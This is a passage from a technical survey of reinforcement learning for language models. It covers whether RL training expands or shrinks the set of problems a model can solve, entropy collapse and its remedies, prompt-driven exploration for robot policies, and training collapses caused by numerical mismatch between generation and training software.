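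Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the pattern. The researchers removed easily guessed problems from AIME 2024 and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The starting model had valid reasoning for five of six such problems (leaving out one ambiguous case), and the trained model for four of six. The same pattern appeared in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a guess is very unlikely to work.

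They explain this partly by the size of the action space. Programs that learned Go or Atari games could start from random play and keep improving, but random text almost never earns a reward. The starting model's habits make success possible, but they also keep rollouts close to what the model already writes. Most samples that stray far from those habits are nonsense and earn nothing. Training on text from a stronger model avoids this problem. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every $k$ tested.

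### Longer training on more kinds of task

NVIDIA researchers working on a training method called ProRL took the opposite view in 2025. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, they argued that coverage shrinks only in areas where the starting model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add new abilities elsewhere.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes similarly prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in code and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains could come from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve.

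Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models at much larger $k$, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They sorted questions by whether each model solved them at least once. For the second version of ProRL, the counts were:

| | Both solved | Only ProRL solved | Only the starting model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

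ProRL solved some questions that the starting model did not, and most of them were outside mathematics, as its developers predicted. It also lost more questions than it gained, both in mathematics and outside it. Some of these gains and losses are due to luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a sample of that size, so two samples from the same model would disagree on many such questions. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL had 3.6 times as many losses as gains.

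Results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

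Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of correct-looking reasoning from other AI systems under the starting model and ProRL. Lower perplexity means a model is more likely to write the text. On Olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, training lowered the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's text from 1.41 to 1.28. On AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, training raised the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's text from 8.76 to 14.91, so reasoning that the starting model rarely wrote became even less likely.

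A comparison with imitation shows that the starting model could have learned more than it did from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one to imitate written solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Coverage at $k = 256$ fell on four of six benchmarks after DAPO and on none after imitation.

### Which questions a run gains and loses

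The strongest 2026 evidence that training can extend the set of problems a model can solve comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues' *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The model began solving some problems early in training that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

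Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that have nothing left to add to pass@256. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

per unit. At $p = 1/8$, pass@256 is already 1 to within about $10^{-15}$. One correct rollout in eight therefore suggests that the problem has no room to improve on this measure, but training continues to narrow the ways in which the policy solves it. The argument slightly overstates the case, because a single success can also be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a pass@256 of about 92%.

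Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and it fell further as the number of successes increased.

Chen and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the rule that a policy can't learn from a success it never samples. Unless the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, eight failures make all eight texts less likely and move probability to texts the policy hasn't tried. GRPO does subtract the average, so a group of eight failures would produce no update. The chess method described earlier did something similar to the negative reward by deleting moves. In both cases, failures can widen the search, but they don't direct it toward any particular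 alternative.

Failing 256 times is weaker evidence than failing 8,192 times that the starting model can't solve a problem, so some of the newly solved problems may have had low but useful success rates before training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts questions by how well the starting model does on them and traces the lost coverage mainly to "boundary" questions, which the model solves only rarely. On these questions, training may settle on a wrong approach before the model has sampled the right one. Updates from other questions change the same weights, so they can also make the right approach rarer before the model's next try. The model has little coverage to lose on questions far beyond its ability.

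These findings are more compatible than the original dispute suggests. Training can teach a model to solve new questions, especially when easier questions improve the skills that harder ones need. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for choosing problems that build skills in this way. Among rarely solved questions, though, a model trained with the standard recipe usually loses the ability to solve more than it gains.

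### How training lowers entropy

The losses are closely tied to entropy collapse, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. This collapse can happen even if every correct answer earns the same reward.

Suppose a policy can solve a question with a common method, which it uses 30% of the time, or a rare one, which it uses 3% of the time. The other 67% of its answers are wrong. Take the simplest kind of policy, with a separate adjustable score $z_a$ for each output $a$ and probabilities proportional to $e^{z_a}$. The average policy-gradient update is

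$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Both methods earn a reward of 1, but the score of the common one rises ten times as fast because the policy samples it ten times as often. With $\eta = 5$, two updates have this effect:

| | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 3.0% | 67% | 0.73 |
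| After one update | 76% | 3.1% | 21% | 0.64 |
| After two updates | 93% | 1.8% | 5% | 0.29 |

The rare method ends up less likely than it was at the start, although the method never fails. If another question can only be solved by that method, the model may have become worse at solving that question. A real model shares its weights among all outputs, so the numbers are only an illustration.

Not every fall in entropy is a loss. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, discuss a finding by Cui and colleagues from 2025 that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line as entropy falls. If the line held throughout a run, accuracy would have to stop improving once the entropy was gone. Huang and colleagues explain part of this relation by splitting the entropy of whole answers into

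$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-},$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy, $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct answers and $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones. The term $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct and never exceeds 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

Suppose entropy is 20 among correct answers ($H^{+}$) and 80 among incorrect ones ($H^{-}$). Raising accuracy from 30% to 70% then lowers total entropy from about 63 to 39, even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. A falling entropy curve therefore doesn't prove that a run is losing useful variety, because the harmful change is a fall in $H^{+}$.

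### Noise that adds up

Huang and colleagues also show that entropy can fall even when the updates don't favour any output. Suppose two equally good wordings each have a probability of 50%, and a noisy update randomly moves one of them up or down by 10 points. On average the probabilities don't change, but either move lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. A later update can undo the move, but over many updates the policy tends to drift towards one wording or the other.

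The same thing happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples and every sample gets a reward of 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the weights stay the same on average from one step to the next, while expected entropy falls, as long as entropy is concave along the path of each update. A single step can raise entropy. The decline comes from repetition, because each step starts from a model the previous step's noise has already changed.

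They then reversed the sign and gave every sample a reward of −1. The theory still predicts that entropy falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though penalizing likely outputs the most would seem to raise it. Huang and colleagues observed such drops.

The evidence from actual reinforcement learning is less direct. PPO and GRPO compare each reward with a baseline, which reduces noise in the updates. In Huang and colleagues' tests, using a baseline also slowed the loss of entropy, with similar final rewards on the training questions. This is consistent with noise being a major cause, but the bias towards frequent answers in the example above occurs even without noise, so both probably contribute. Numerical mismatches in the training software can also make entropy swing.

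### Asymmetric clipping and other remedies

PPO's clipping mostly holds back rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 1% gets no further push above 1.2% on one batch, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. DAPO sets the lower and upper sides of the range separately:

$$\text{clip}(r_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}).$$

*Scaling Up RL* set the lower clipping limit to 0.2 and the upper to 0.4. If every batch raised a token's probability by the maximum allowed, a token starting at 1% would need 22 batches to reach 50% with the old upper limit of 0.2, and 12 with 0.4. Because the lower limit stayed at 0.2, the probability of rare tokens can't fall any faster than before. DAPO also skips questions whose rollouts all succeed or all fail.

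NVIDIA's researchers found that the higher upper limit helped retain entropy. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely during rollouts, only delayed the collapse in entropy. A small KL penalty with regular resets of the reference model had a stronger and more stable effect.

Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's, so remedies have to be judged by pass@k as well as by entropy. The table compares several choices on accuracy and on coverage at $k = 256$.

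| Comparison | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO against GRPO, on Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 26.5 against 25.1 | 67.0 against 68.3 |
| Reinforce++ against GRPO, on Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 28.0 against 25.1 | 69.7 against 68.3 |
| 5 passes over the data against 20, average of Minerva and OlympiadBench (Chen and colleagues) | 37.3 against 37.7 | 75.2 against 70.6 |
| Imitation against DAPO, on Minerva (Wu and colleagues) | 36.0 against 40.8 | 66.9 against 55.2 |

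In Yue and colleagues' test, DAPO had slightly higher accuracy but lower coverage than GRPO, and it needed three to six times as many samples per batch. Reinforce++, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic, did slightly better than GRPO on both measures, and its coverage was marginally above the starting model's 69.1. The differences between algorithms are small. Of the remedies in the table, stopping early has the smallest drawback, since it loses less than half a point of accuracy and keeps almost 5 points of coverage.

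Yue and colleagues also tried 32 rollouts per question instead of 8. This improved pass@128, although the run was shorter and its pass@1 was lower. A KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the original.

Bayesian Boundary Gating, a newer method from Chen and colleagues, targets the causes more directly. It estimates how much each problem can still add to coverage and shifts training towards the problems that can add the most. On two difficult benchmarks, it improved average scores across the whole range of $k$, while the standard methods fell below the starting model at large $k$.

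Huang and colleagues changed the KL penalty so that it applies only to variety among correct answers. For each correct answer $i$, they take the logarithm $d_i$ of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and penalise

$$d_i - \bar d,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average over the correct answers in the group. If three correct answers have values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1. The method lowers the reward of the answer that has gained most and raises the rewards of the other two. An ordinary KL penalty would lower all three, and so would hold back accuracy too. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, the new penalty reached higher accuracy than an ordinary one that preserved a similar amount of variety. Training without any penalty gave the best accuracy on questions like those in training, but performance collapsed on a much harder set.

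### Changing the instruction instead of the action

All these remedies still rely on the policy to sample a success by itself. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the instruction the policy receives. The paper mainly studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. Exploration usually adds random noise to those movements, but small variations on a bad plan tend to fail in the same way.

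In one simulated task, a robot told to "close the microwave" picked up a mug, moved it towards the microwave and stalled, much as it would in a familiar task of putting a mug inside. Changing the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts" made the robot push the door and sometimes close it, with no change to the model's weights.

Prompt Driven Exploration (PDE) finds such instructions over ten rounds. In each round, a second model processes recordings of the robot's attempts, summarises what went wrong and writes five new instructions for each task. The robot tries each instruction ten times, and PDE keeps any that succeeds at least once. The reward always depends on the original task, so an oddly worded instruction is acceptable if it leads the robot to complete that task.

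PPO then trains the robot on a mixture of the original instruction and the new ones. When the robot succeeds 10% of the time with the original, it gets that instruction in 20% of attempts, and the share rises to 100% once the success rate reaches 50%. To transfer what it learns, each update also raises the probability of successful movements under the original instruction $p_g$ as well as the instruction $p$ that produced them. It does this by replacing the usual log-probability with the average

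$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, p_g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, p),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $a_t$ is its movement. On one group of ten tasks, this gave a training success rate of 59.6%, compared with 49.6% for updates under the original instruction alone.

The main test ran a model called π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks. "Hard" tasks are the 47 on which it initially succeeded less than 10% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent, all measured with the original instruction.

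| Method | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise in the movements | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Reward for novelty | 10.5 | 55.5 |
| Learned noise with a reward for entropy | 17.2 | 60.6 |
| PDE | 19.5 | 63.3 |

The novelty reward used random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. The robot earns a bonus when the prediction is poor, which usually means the scene is unfamiliar. The bonus did worse than ordinary noise, probably because most unfamiliar scenes have nothing to do with the task. PDE led the entropy reward by 2 points on hard tasks, but the standard errors are about 4 to 5 points, so this is not firm evidence that PDE works better.

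Randomly rewording the instructions wasn't enough. On ten altered tasks, the robot succeeded 6.8% of the time before training when given paraphrases written without watching it, and it never succeeded on nine of the ten. With PDE's instructions, it succeeded 29.2% of the time.

PDE can start learning where action noise fails, but it made no progress on most tasks with no initial success. Jiang and colleagues highlight tasks on which PDE did learn from no initial success. In one, the robot still failed every time after 30 training steps but succeeded 81.8% of the time after 120, while action noise stayed at zero. Another robot model, GR00T, started with no successes on 49 tasks. PDE ended with some success on 11 of them and action noise on 9, and 35 stayed at zero with both methods. For a third model, π0, each method had some success on 13 of 49 such tasks, and noise completely solved two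 on which PDE scored zero.

On a real robot arm, average success on three tasks rose from 15% to 45% with PDE and to 20% with ordinary PPO, after 128 training attempts per task. Each average comes from only 60 test attempts.

The benefit didn't last on language tasks. On competitive programming problems, a model trained with PDE solved 53.1% of a held-out sample after three batches, compared with 36.0% without it, but ordinary training finished ahead. On AIME 2026, PDE led by 48.9% to 45.8% after the first round of training, and both methods ended at 53.3%. Ordinary training already produced many correct answers on both tasks, so a new instruction could help less than on a task where every attempt fails. Jiang and colleagues also note that PDE can only bring out movements that the robot's policy has already learned.

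## Why training runs collapse

A training collapse is a sudden, lasting fall in reward or output quality during a run. The loss of entropy described above is instead gradual, and a model that has lost variety can still be accurate. A faulty reward can also ruin a model's output, but most of the collapses below happened on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer.

### What a collapse looks like

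In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at mathematics for 280 steps and then got worse. Its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the weight change indicated by each batch, also became unstable.

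In the same study, the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero between steps 1,610 and 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only after the reward had begun to fall, and estimates of how far each update moved the policy looked normal for the first 700 steps. A developer watching only the gradient norm and these estimates would have noticed the problem late.

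Entropy can rise or fall when a run collapses. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Meituan that handles text, images and sound, describes a run in which entropy rose sharply and the answers filled with garbled tokens. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team in which entropy fell sharply.

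A jump in output length may be the earliest sign of collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics. The model's average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, and its accuracy collapsed around step 300.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that collapse was often irreversible, even when they restored an earlier copy of the model, retuned the clipping limits and switched to different questions.

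### Rewards for texts, updates for tokens

One suspected cause of collapse is that the reward applies to a whole text, while PPO and GRPO adjust the probability of each token separately. In December 2025 the Qwen team worked out when per-token updates are a valid way to optimize a whole-text reward.

The quantity to maximise is the average reward of texts written by the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The texts in a batch come from a slightly different policy $\mu$, so each one needs a weight:

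$$J_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right].$$

This reweighting is called importance sampling. If the current policy is twice as likely as $\mu$ to write a certain text, that text counts double. The weight is a product of one ratio per token. Writing each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_t (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t,$$

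where the approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the $\delta_t$ together. Since a constant doesn't affect the gradient, the right-hand side has the same gradient as a simple sum of token ratios. That leads to the token objective:

$$J_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\, R(x,y)\right].$$

The exact gradient multiplies every token's contribution by the ratio for the whole text, while the token version uses only each token's own ratio.

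Whether this matters depends on the size of the $\delta_t$ and the length of the text. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, the exact weight of a 100-token text is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. At 1,000 tokens the two figures are 2.72 and 2, and at 10,000 tokens they are about 22,000 and 11.

Each token's ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

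Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same policy with the same weights, but the text-generating software computes $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and the training software computes $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The first factor measures the mismatch between training and inference. The second measures staleness, the change in the weights since the model wrote the text. The token objective is a good approximation only if both factors stay close to 1. PPO's clipping limits the second factor, and the original GRPO formula leaves out the first.

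Zheng and colleagues tested this account on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch large, they used 8-bit numbers in the software that generated text and 16-bit numbers in the training software. They made one update per batch, so there was no staleness. The plain policy gradient with a correction for mismatch was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Updating token by token therefore did not cause a collapse by itself when the ratio was right.

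### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers use separate programs for generation and training because each is optimised for speed at its own job. Generation produces one token after another, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. The programs add the same numbers in different orders, and because the numbers are stored with limited precision, the order affects the result.

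Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Because results are rounded, the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.003 to 1 rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 does so again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. The same program can therefore give different results when it processes a different number of texts at once, because that may change the order of its sums.

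Small errors add up over a long text. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 tokens, the log of the whole-text ratio has a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1,$$

so the ratio is typically off by a factor of about $e^1 \approx 2.7$ in one direction or the other. At 32,768 tokens the typical factor is about 6. If the errors all leaned the same way, an average of only 0.001 per token would multiply the ratio by 22,000 over 10,000 tokens.

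Exact weights would correct for this but waste most of the data, because a few texts with very large weights dominate the average. If the log-ratio follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a weighted batch is about as informative as an unweighted batch 37% as large. At 32,768 tokens, the figure is 4%.

Real errors also vary widely from token to token. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the generating and training programs gave nearly the same probabilities for most tokens. But after "The problem states", the generating program produced "that", while the training program gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

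*LongCat-Next* reports worse cases, in which a token could have a probability above 0.4 when the model wrote it and about 0.01 in the training program, while the other tokens in the same text differed by only about 0.001 on average. That one token changes the log-ratio by 3.7, more than the typical total from 10,000 tokens with errors of 0.01 each. The rest of the answer then continues from a token that is very unlikely under the training program.

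### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and in each layer a router picks a few of them to process each token. If two experts are almost tied for the last spot, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. The layer's output may then change by much more than the rounding error.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference program, then ran the answers through the training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts the second time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no separate experts. Tokens whose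 two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in Qwen3-8B.

Weight updates also change which experts the routers choose. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same text, so a token's ratio could vary widely even when the two programs agreed.

The version of routing replay by Ma and colleagues records which experts the generating program used and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can continue to learn. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and cut the number of extreme tokens by a factor of ten, but slowed training by 3.45%.

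A drawback of routing replay is that the model trains with experts its current router might not pick. Zheng and colleagues found that, with one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but brought no benefit. With several updates per batch, their runs without replay collapsed early. Ma and colleagues had reported gains even with one update, but their runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated text at higher precision.

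### Capping, masking and discarding

Most corrections multiply a token's update by its mismatch ratio $k = \pi_{\text{old}} / \mu_{\text{old}}$ but limit extreme values. Truncation caps $k$ at a threshold $C$, while masking drops tokens whose $k$ exceeds $C$. A two-sided mask also drops tokens with very small ratios.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. If $p$ is the training program's probability for the token, then

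$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$. A token with $p = 0.1$ has a ratio of 1.9, and one with $p = 0.99$ has a ratio of 1.01, although the underlying disagreement is the same. Their measurements showed that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on confidence. They therefore cap $e^{\varepsilon}$ at $1 + \lambda$, which gives a weight of

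$$\min\big(k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big).$$

The table shows how the rules treat four tokens, with $C = 2$, a two-sided mask from 0.5 to 2, and $\lambda = 1$ as an illustration.

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Exact ratio | Truncated | Masked | Two-sided mask | Cap by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
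| 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.01 |

Across three mixture-of-experts models, the confidence-based cap had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks. However, the cap for near-certain tokens can become narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities. A floor on $1-p$ prevents this, and without it average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

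The first row of the table shows the problem LongCat-Next had. Every rule gives the token in that row little or no weight, yet truncation and masking delayed the collapse by only a few steps, probably because the tokens after it keep their ordinary weights even though they continue from a mistake. Meituan's developers instead discarded the whole text if any token's two probabilities differed by more than a set amount, or if the text's entropy was far above the batch average.

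Results for these corrections vary a lot between set-ups. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, token-level truncation prevented the collapse, but most of the other corrections led to a more complete collapse than using no correction. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, raise two general objections to them. The usual implementations need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to the computation for training. The corrections also tune the policy as the training program computes it, while users receive text from the generating program.

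*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) avoids ratios. Suppose two next tokens are equally good, and the training program gives each a probability of 50% while the generating program gives them 60% and 40%. The first token then appears more often in the batch. If texts that reach this point usually earn an above-average reward, training raises the first token's probability more often than the second's. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't cancel this drift, because the average covers whole answers, not this point in the text.

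Their method changes the gradient instead. Let $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ be the direction that makes token $v$ more likely, where $p_v$ is the training program's probability and $q_v$ the generating program's. For the sampled token $y_t$, they replace $s_{y_t}$ with

$$s_{y_t} - \sum_v q_v s_v.$$

This quantity averages to zero over the sampled tokens, so the drift disappears and only the link between tokens and rewards remains. If the two programs agree exactly, the second term is zero and nothing changes.

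### One ratio for the whole text

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team published in July 2025, gives all the tokens in a text the same ratio:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If it leaves a narrow range in the direction the reward favours, clipping removes the entire text from the update.

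Zheng, Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO misuses importance sampling, which corrects for a difference between two distributions only on average over many samples. GRPO draws just one token at each position, so its weights can be very uneven. If the probability of a token in a wrong answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.10 since the model wrote it, GRPO weights that token's update by 10. GSPO gives all the tokens in that answer the same weight.

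The averaging also makes GSPO tolerant of small numerical errors. Independent errors of 0.01 per token leave an error of 0.0001 in the mean log-ratio of a 10,000-token text. GSPO's clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO's limits still allow large changes, since a mean ratio of 1.0004 over 10,000 tokens means the whole text has become 55 times as likely.

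GSPO trained Qwen3-30B-A3B stably without routing replay, which GRPO needed. It also learned faster than GRPO, despite clipping about a hundred times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues compared the two methods with eight updates per batch. GRPO crashed at step 120 with a best average of 48.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, while GSPO reached 66.8% without crashing.

The same averaging can hide a single bad token. If one token in a 1,000-token text has a ratio of 0.025 and the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.996. A mismatch filter that used this mean with ordinary limits would let the text through. *HISPO* (2026) raises the related objection that one factor for an entire chain of reasoning cannot distinguish between its parts.

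The Qwen team's December paper accepts token ratios as a valid approximation when they stay near 1, and its experiments clip individual tokens. Both papers describe uncontrolled ratios as dangerous, but the later one shows that they can be controlled without using a ratio for the whole text.

### A numerical fault or an optimisation problem?

Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch to BF16. BF16 uses 8 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision. The older FP16 format uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, which makes it eight times as precise. In the rounding example above, FP16 gives 1.0059 whichever way the numbers are added.

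Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16 because its range is narrow. Training software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. BF16 became standard because its wider range makes this step unnecessary. Qi and colleagues argue that the wider range matters less once a model has finished its initial training.

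Switching to FP16 brought the two programs' probabilities much closer together. It made training more stable and raised rewards with several algorithms, including plain policy gradients, GRPO and GSPO, and with ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. The benefit came from the training itself, since FP16 didn't make the model better at mathematics before training.

Zhang and colleagues disagree that precision is the root cause. In their runs, the mismatch grew with the gradient norm, and reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. An FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 one. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects, but they leave the mechanism open.

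Their remedy is to reduce the learning rate during the run. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the expected progress per step but cuts the harm from gradient noise to about a quarter. A permanently low rate would slow progress in the early steps, when training is still safe, so their schedule halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

The interval between cuts to the learning rate is based on when answer length jumps. The error in the gradient is provably at most proportional to the square of the text's length, so tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the jump came at about step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the jump came at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best.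 The resulting rule of thumb is an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps, but it rests on two closely related models and three intervals for each.

The strongest evidence for the numerical explanation comes from VeXact, a text generator built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. It uses the same model code and order of operations as the training program, so the two compute exactly the same probabilities. With VeXact, the 30-billion-weight model that had declined after step 280 kept improving, to a training reward of 0.753 and a score of 0.534 on AIME 2024. The smaller model's reward stayed around 0.93 under GRPO. The result held with two other random seeds, and training with VeXact was also more stable on another set of problems and with a Llama model.

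The same study shows how the mismatch misdirects training. During the first ten steps of one run with ordinary software, 17.3% of sampled tokens became less likely in the text generator when their reward should have made them more likely, or the reverse, compared with none under VeXact. The ordinary software came close to VeXact's results when it capped individual tokens' weights and discarded texts with a large total mismatch. Developers without a zero-mismatch run for comparison would have to find the right thresholds by trial and error.

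These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. VeXact shows that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse with everything else unchanged, so the mismatch was a necessary cause in those runs. That result leaves open whether the size of the mismatch can change, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that large updates make it grow.

The failed FP16 run doesn't refute the numerical explanation either, because FP16 reduces rounding errors without eliminating them. If FP16 starts with an eighth of BF16's error, an eightfold growth during training would bring it to the level at which BF16 started. Zhang and colleagues' set-up still needs to be run with VeXact and the original learning rate. If training collapsed under those conditions, the cause would have to be the optimisation itself.

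### When the correction causes the collapse

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a correction that made training less stable. ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, and it uses less than 3% of them for any token. Baidu combined GSPO with a two-sided mask for mismatch, applied to the geometric mean ratio for the whole text. Any text whose ratio fell outside the permitted range contributed nothing to the update.

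Entropy collapsed early in the run, though the report uses "entropy collapse" more broadly than usual, to mean a sharp early change in either direction. The developers found that the mask was removing many low-entropy answers, in which the model was confident of most tokens. As well as removing numerical errors, the mask had therefore changed which kinds of answer the model learned from.

ERNIE's developers solved this by keeping GSPO's whole-text ratio for limiting updates but applying the mismatch mask to individual tokens, so a few bad tokens no longer removed the rest of the answer. Training was then stable. LongCat-Next's developers do nearly the opposite and discard an entire text because of one token. However, their filter removes a text only for a single extreme disagreement, while ERNIE's original mask used an average over the text. A developer who filters texts in either way would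 be wise to check whether the discarded ones differ from the rest in entropy, length or difficulty.

### Length, stale samples and feedback loops

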